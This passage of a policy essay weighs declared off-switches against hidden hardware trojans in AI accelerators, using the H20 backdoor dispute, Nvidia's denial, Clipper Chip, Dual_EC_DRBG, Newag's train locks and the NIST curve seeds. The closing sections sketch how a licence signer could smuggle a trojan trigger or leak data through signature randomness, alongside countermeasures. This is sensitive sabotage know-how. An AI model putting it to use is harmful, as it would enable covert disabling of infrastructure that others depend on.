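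The shortage could also set friendly countries against one another. Leonard describes an exercise in which European officials considered what would happen if Taiwan's chip exports fell by half. They were confident their economies would cope until the delegates playing Taipei and Washington said all the remaining chips would go to the United States, because Taiwan relied on US military support. Medical supplies such as pacemakers and insulin pumps would also run short. A government that deliberately destroyed the fabs would have to answer to its allies for these shortages, and some might refuse to help it in the war.

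An automatic trigger could impose these costs when there was no war at all. Suppose that a system designed to detect an invasion had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm each day. Over ten years, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.99999³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 3.6%.

If a mistake cost $3 trillion, the expected loss over the decade would be about $110 billion, even if China never invaded. Requiring a person to confirm the alarm would reduce this danger but make the threat less credible.

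### Failures that look like sabotage

A cluster of American outages in November 2026 showed how easily people can take ordinary failures for an attack. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, give the following sequence:

- **November 11:** A failure at Microsoft disrupted email and other services worldwide. The company traced it to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer.
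- **November 13:** A network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the country for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years.
- **November 16:** A software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments, and United Airlines had an outage of its own.
- **November 17:** Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency all reported problems. The agency's classified network had gone down during routine maintenance.

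The Trump administration found no evidence that the outages were linked or that an attacker had caused them. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) also reported no sign of state activity. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told reporters he was 98% certain that it was not a cyberattack, according to Tangermann's *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing* (2026), which also reports panic buying.

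Some of the president's supporters did not believe the official account. The activist Laura Loomer called the outages "very clearly a coordinated cyber attack" and accused the country's leaders of lying (Matthews, 2026, *MAGA questions Trump administration after wave of tech outages*). She offered no evidence, but real attacks at around the same time made the suspicion harder to dismiss. Researchers found malicious code in scripts from the software company Optimizely that were associated with 178 organisations, and someone breached an unclassified CIA system.

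All this happened while the United States was not in a military crisis with China. Suppose that a cluster of failures is ten times as likely with sabotage as without it. An official who starts with a 0.1% suspicion of sabotage should raise it to only about 1%. In a tense week over Taiwan, the same official might start at 5%, and the same failures should then raise that suspicion to about 34%, which could be enough to put forces on alert.

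During a crisis, a faulty software update could stop thousands of AI chips in a Chinese data center at once, and examining their circuits for a trojan could take months. If Beijing already suspected that American chips contained trojans, it might retaliate for sabotage that had never happened. A licence system could also fail by accident, but the key holder could admit the fault and resume issuing licences, which would be fairly convincing evidence that it had meant no harm.

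### The UN norms on hidden functions

In 2015, government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Israel, agreed at the United Nations on 11 norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. Under one of them, states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the supply chain, so that users can trust the security of digital products, and should try to prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions". The General Assembly called on all its members to follow the experts' report. In 2021 another group of experts added more detailed guidance, including that states consider prohibiting the introduction of such hidden functions into products.

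A trojan that stops a chip is a very clear example of a harmful hidden function. A documented off-switch is not hidden, so this norm seems to permit it. The EUV shutdown is harder to classify because it is unclear whether TSMC agreed to it.

The norms are voluntary, however, with no inspections or penalties, and they do not limit actions that international law otherwise allows. A government that set off a trojan while defending Taiwan could claim lawful self-defence. The US government has also described the norms as applying in peacetime, which leaves open whether a state may install a trojan in peacetime for use in a war.

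Another norm is that states should not damage critical infrastructure in violation of international law. Under the 2021 guidance, each state decides which infrastructure is critical, so China could include its AI data centers. A further norm is that states should consider the wider context and the difficulty of attribution before responding to an incident. That is sensible advice for a week like the one in November, but it does not specify how much evidence a state needs before it responds.

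The UN norms also don't settle whether a supplier may openly stop a product from working by refusing service or a licence. In 2020, China proposed stricter rules in its Global Initiative on Data Security, which would bar companies from installing backdoors to control users' systems and from exploiting users' dependence on their products for "illegitimate interests". Beijing could argue that the second rule covers refusing a licence, while Washington would probably call the refusal ordinary enforcement of its export controls.

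## What happens when a buyer finds or suspects a hidden switch?

A buyer who only suspects a hidden switch can still harm the supplier, because the supplier cannot easily prove that its chips are clean. Nvidia has had this problem since July 2025, when China's internet regulator demanded that it explain whether its chips could be turned off remotely. The regulator has published no evidence, and American export rules and China's support for its own chipmakers probably explain most of Nvidia's losses there. Finding a real trojan would do more damage, but how much is hard to predict. A Polish train maker, for example, won a very large contract five months after hackers reported hidden locks in its trains.

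### China's accusation against the H20

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China without a licence, and in May members of Congress proposed location checks in the Chip Security Act. The administration let sales resume in July after intense lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

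About two weeks later, on July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 and hand over documents, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. A backdoor is a hidden way to enter or control a system. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature, according to TRT World.

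The lawmakers had called for adding tracking to future chips, which is not evidence that existing chips have it. The regulator did not name the experts, but it may have been referring to American papers on adding location checks or firmware licences to chips of the H100's generation, which includes the H20. Those papers describe something Nvidia could build, while the word "mature" suggests that Nvidia had already built it.

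Chinese law does not normally treat a summons like the one Nvidia received as an administrative penalty (Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* includes a translation of the statement). Chinese experts quoted in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) said that a confirmed backdoor would badly damage Nvidia's business worldwide.

Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then wrote in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that Nvidia's chips do not have kill switches and should not have them.

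Nvidia was earning billions of dollars a quarter from the H20, so it had reason to deny a backdoor whether or not there was one. But a false denial could ruin the company if exposed, so the denial is some evidence that Nvidia's managers knew of no backdoor. They might not have known about a trojan added at the fab. Beijing had its own reasons to raise the subject, because suspicion of the H20 helped Chinese chipmakers and gave the government something to bargain with.

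### What Chinese regulators and buyers did next

In August 2025, according to press reports, Chinese officials discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for China. By November Beijing had reportedly told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips. The officials did not publish a technical finding about a backdoor with any of these steps.

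Nvidia's business in China shrank. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that China provided 9% of the company's sales in fiscal 2026, which ended in January. Nvidia's outlook for the following quarter left out all data-center computing revenue from China. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI accelerator servers fell from roughly 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, when Chinese makers' share reached 41%.

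The accusation can explain only a small part of that fall, because it came with five months of 2025 left. Suppose that it immediately cut Nvidia's share by 20 percentage points and that sales were even through the year. The average for 2025 would then drop by

20 × 5/12 ≈ 8 points,

or about a fifth of the 40-point fall since 2022. Most of the decline must have had other causes, such as American export controls and Beijing's promotion of domestic chips.

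The cause of the losses in 2026 is less clear. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who said in November that American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips. A Chinese company that expects Washington to cut off its supply has reason to buy from Huawei even if it is certain that Nvidia's chips contain no switch. Sales figures don't show how much of the loss came from that worry and how much from fear of a backdoor.

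The behaviour of Chinese companies that could choose for themselves is more informative. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) presents data suggesting that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is about a million chips if each needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials worried in June about purchases through overseas subsidiaries. Companies would hardly have gone to so much trouble if they had thought a hidden switch was likely.

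Beijing's worry may have been sincere despite the companies' behaviour. A company that expects to replace its accelerators in four years can reasonably ignore a switch that someone might use only in a war, but a government planning for that war has to take the switch into account.

American behaviour is also slight evidence that Nvidia's chips have no hidden switch. By late November 2026, Americans were debating whether their government was doing enough to keep advanced chips from China, according to PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026). The government would worry less about smuggling if it could secretly stop the chips. But very few officials would know about a trojan, and the rest would be just as alarmed whether or not one existed.

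### Nvidia's case against open and secret switches

Reber mainly argues that a control built into the hardware creates a single point of failure. Anyone who learned how to operate the control could disable the chips, and the owner could not remove it. When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in ordinary processors, companies and governments hurried to fix them. Reber thinks deliberately adding a weakness would reverse the policy of fixing such flaws and make customers distrust American technology.

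He also notes that Nvidia's chips have civilian uses, including in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. He rejects the comparison with a phone that its owner can lock remotely, because the owner controls that feature. He writes that a kill switch would be like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold.

Supporters of documented off-switches have a fairly good answer on physical attacks, since the design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* has no single block that an attacker could defeat to unlock a chip. Ansari also describes a proposal to base a central control processor on OpenTitan or Caliptra, security designs that anyone can inspect. Nvidia's objection applies more strongly to the organisation that issues the licences. If licences lasted three days and the organisation couldn't issue new ones for five, every chip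 could be idle for two days, regardless of how many blocks it had.

The argument about civilian uses is weaker against a switch limited to data-center accelerators, since a game console or a scanner with its own processor would not need one. It still applies to a hospital that relies on a data center. A buyer could consent to a documented switch as a condition of sale. Some car lenders install devices that stop a borrower's car from starting when payments lapse, so Reber's car example is less absurd than he suggests. But borrowers with other choices tend to avoid such loans, and chip buyers might do the same.

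Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, because a required switch would make its chips harder to sell abroad. In CPO Magazine's view, the post was addressed to American lawmakers at least as much as to Beijing. James Petrie has an interest in showing that his off-switch can work. The lawmakers who want location checks mainly want to stop China from getting the chips, and would not bear the cost of lost sales.

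### The Clipper Chip and a borrowed backdoor

Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the Clinton administration introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed it to encrypt communications while still letting government agencies read them. The chip was voluntary and cost manufacturers $16 to $26 per unit. Few manufacturers other than AT&T used it.

In 1994 a researcher showed that a 16-bit check protected the government's access. The check had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could find one that passed by trial and error. The chip would then encrypt messages the government could not read. The government abandoned the project in 1996.

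Reber presents the flaw as a danger to users, but its best-known effect was to let them escape surveillance. The Clipper Chip is therefore better evidence that declared controls can fail and deter buyers than that criminals will take them over. It is also an imperfect guide to AI chips, because buyers could easily get encryption without the Clipper Chip, while a company that wants the fastest accelerators has few suppliers.

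A later NSA backdoor supports Reber's warning better. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, notes that the agency had inserted a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method of generating random numbers for encryption. Anyone who knew a secret relationship between two of its constants could predict its output. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 led to reports that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million to use the method in its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

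In 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed that someone had inserted unauthorised code into its firewalls. Juniper had chosen its own value for one of the two constants, hoping to avoid the NSA's backdoor, but the unauthorised code included a replacement for it. The intruder could then exploit the weakness in the method's design without needing the agency's secret. CPO Magazine reports suspicions that the Chinese government backed the hackers, although it mistakenly describes the firewalls as RSA's.

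### The Polish trains that would not restart

In 2022, trains made by the Polish company Newag began to break down mysteriously after other companies serviced them. The best-documented cases involved the repair company SPS Mieczkowski, whose engineers found no error. The regional railway Koleje Dolnośląskie charged SPS penalties that eventually reached 2 million zloty (€462,000). It also sent the trains back to Newag, which charged an additional fee and found that they worked, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (2023).

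The first good clue came from trains that SPS had never serviced, which also would not start after standing in sheds for ten days. SPS then turned to Dragon Sector, a group of Polish hackers, who copied the software from the trains' control computers and converted it into a form they could read.

Dragon Sector reported finding code that stopped a train from restarting after it had been stationary for ten days. The hackers think someone at Newag had treated a long stop as a sign of repairs, then realised this also caught parked trains. The group later found a version that locked trains at competitors' workshops. Some software also rejected replacement parts with unapproved serial numbers. Pressing a sequence of buttons in the driver's cab could lift the lock until a software update removed that option. The group examined 29 trains and found locks in 24.

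None of these triggers needed a remote command. Dragon Sector told Railway Technology that nobody could update the trains' software over the mobile network or the internet. A built-in counter could likewise expose a chip trojan by accident, though the trojan's circuits would be much harder to search than software that examiners can copy.

Newag denies planting the locks. It blames interference by third parties and says nobody has proved that it wrote the disputed code. *Biała księga chronologia* (2025), Newag's Polish white paper, argues that the company cannot be responsible for faults caused by hacking, and that the hackers endangered passengers by publicly explaining their methods. Dragon Sector says it did not modify the original software. In its copyright lawsuit, Newag itself says that the group's experts installed no modified software. This makes it harder to blame them for the faults,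 though Newag may mean some other kind of interference.

SPS has an interest too, because hidden locks would excuse its failure to repair the trains. But Dragon Sector also found locks in other operators' trains. Janusz Cieszyński, a former digital affairs minister, confirmed that the group had told the authorities in May 2023, seven months before the public heard about it.

Polish antitrust and law enforcement authorities took up the case, according to Rollingstock World's *Newaggate*. Regional prosecutors in Kraków took over a criminal investigation into suspected fraud and interference with important computer data, and a parliamentary group held three hearings in early 2024. Newag sued Dragon Sector and SPS for copyright infringement, and a Warsaw court held the first hearing in August 2024. The EU's highest court has ruled that lawful users may decompile software to correct errors in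 some circumstances, which may help the defence. No court is publicly known to have ruled on who wrote the locks.

### Why a supplier cannot easily prove its innocence

Dragon Sector could support its accusation by pointing to particular lines of code, but if Nvidia's chips are clean, the company has no comparable evidence to show that. In a rare case, someone did remove most of the suspicion about the seeds of the US elliptic-curve standards, but it took more than 25 years.

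Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a curve defined by a few fixed numbers. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published several curves for general use. Its procedure fed an arbitrary number, called a seed, into a scrambling function and used the result to set one of the curve's constants. Nobody could work backward from a desired constant to a seed that would produce it. But someone who knew of a secret weakness could try many seeds and publish one that produced a weak curve. If one curve in a billion had the weakness, finding such a seed would take about a billion attempts.

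Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. The best available explanation was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had derived them from a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but neither he nor his colleague could remember the details. Suspicion was reasonable after the Dual_EC_DRBG affair.

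In 2023, cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for finding out where the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from. A team at Anthropic claimed it on October 15, 2026. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the current time. For P-256, the most widely used curve, that time was 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, and the program accepted the 1,842nd candidate. Valsorda rewrote the procedure and got the same seeds (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026).

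The discovery greatly limits how much choice the NSA could have had. In 2017 two cryptographers had described a way to plant a weak curve that needed about 70 bits of freedom, or 2⁷⁰ possible choices. Even if the agency had picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had only about

63 million × 16 ≈ 1 billion ≈ 2³⁰

choices, which is about a trillion times too few. A puzzle remains, because the procedure produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published and nobody knows why it left out the rest. Valsorda's factor of 16 generously allows for this.

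Most specialists had not been seriously worried, but Valsorda thinks years of speculation harmed public confidence in sound cryptography. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, agrees that such doubt gradually weakens trust. The NSA could probably have prevented the speculation with almost no effort by recording how it made the seeds.

Nvidia could not clear itself in the same way. The seeds are a few short numbers, and once a simple program had reproduced them, coincidence could be ruled out. An accelerator has tens of billions of transistors, and no short program would reproduce their arrangement, which results from many engineers' choices. Nvidia could show its designs to Chinese examiners, but this would reveal trade secrets and would not prove that TSMC had followed the designs.

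A clean inspection lowers suspicion without removing it. Suppose that a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance of a trojan, and that an inspection would find one 60% of the time. If it finds nothing, the buyer's estimate should fall to

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3%.

A government that fears losing most of its AI computing power in a war might still consider that too high.

### What exposure costs

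| | Declared off-switch | Hidden trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | Some customers refuse or want a lower price | No cost, because buyers don't know |
| While the chips are in use | Licences can fail, and hostile owners try to remove the switch | Little cost unless the trojan goes off by accident |
| If someone examines the chip | The examiner finds what the maker described | The secret may come out |
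| After exposure | No secret to expose, though a design flaw or stolen key could cause a scandal | Lost sales, replacements, lawsuits and distrust of the maker and its government |

As an invented example, suppose that a declared switch would cost a supplier $5 billion a year in lost sales for five years, a total of $25 billion, while exposure of a trojan would cost it $200 billion. The trojan would be cheaper on average only if the chance of exposure were below 25 / 200 = 12.5%. At the examination rate assumed earlier, a trojan would have a 92% chance of being exposed within five years, which would make it far more expensive on average.

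However, Nvidia's shareholders would bear most of this cost, not the intelligence agency that planted the trojan, and they may not have agreed to the risk. An agency might therefore choose a trojan that the company would reject, especially if the agency valued the wartime advantage highly.

Other American suppliers would probably suffer too. After Nvidia's public denial, finding a trojan would mean the company had either lied or not known what was in its own chips. Customers could not easily tell which, and neither explanation would reassure them about the next model.

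Newag's experience suggests that exposure does not always ruin a supplier. Its shares fell by as much as 17% on the morning of the reports but closed just over 6% down. In May 2024 Poland's main long-distance railway gave it a contract worth 2.7 billion zloty. Newag disputed the evidence, and Polish railways had few suppliers to choose from. If a hidden switch were found in Nvidia's chips, customers in allied countries might also keep buying if they had no good alternative, but China would have strong reasons to publicise the discovery and replace the chips.

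### Could a declared switch hide a secret one?

Public discussion of declared switches can make buyers search harder for hidden ones. The Chinese regulator cited American tracking proposals when it summoned Nvidia, although Beijing had plenty of other reasons to distrust American hardware. Suppose that an examination costs $2 million, has a 5% chance of finding a trojan if there is one, and would save the buyer $400 million if it did. It is worthwhile once the buyer thinks the chance of a trojan is above

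$2 million / (0.05 × $400 million) = 10%.

Talk that raised a company's suspicion from 5% to 15% would therefore persuade it to examine the chips. Such talk probably has less effect on the Chinese government, which has enough at stake to examine them anyway. An open design that independent engineers could check might even reduce suspicion among customers in friendly countries.

A declared switch could itself contain a trojan, which would be unusually well hidden. Examiners expect the switch's circuits to stop the chip, so a payload that does this would not look out of place. The designer could also add a second, unpublished key or leak stolen data through the switch's random numbers.

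Getting a trigger into an isolated data center is one of the saboteur's hardest problems, and a licence could also carry one in. Petrie's main design signs licences with ECDSA, in which the signer picks a random value for each signature. By trying about a trillion values, the signer could produce a valid licence containing a secret 40-bit pattern. That pattern would appear by chance about 33 times across the 36 trillion licences in the earlier example. If the trojan required it in two successive licences, the chance of even one accidental trigger would be about 1 in 30 billion. The owner could not block the trigger without also blocking the licences its chips needed.

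Engineers can close some of these routes. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a block that identifies each request with the block's serial number and a running count instead of a random number. The owner could predict every outgoing number, so the numbers could not carry hidden data. The count would need about 2,000 bits of one-time memory for daily licences over five years. Some signature schemes allow only one valid signature for each message, so the signer could not choose one that contained a trigger.

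The buyer would still need to know that the chip contained only the published circuits. By photographing a few chips, examiners might spot an altered block among its thousands of neighbours, but they would also have to understand the design to find a trojan built into every block.
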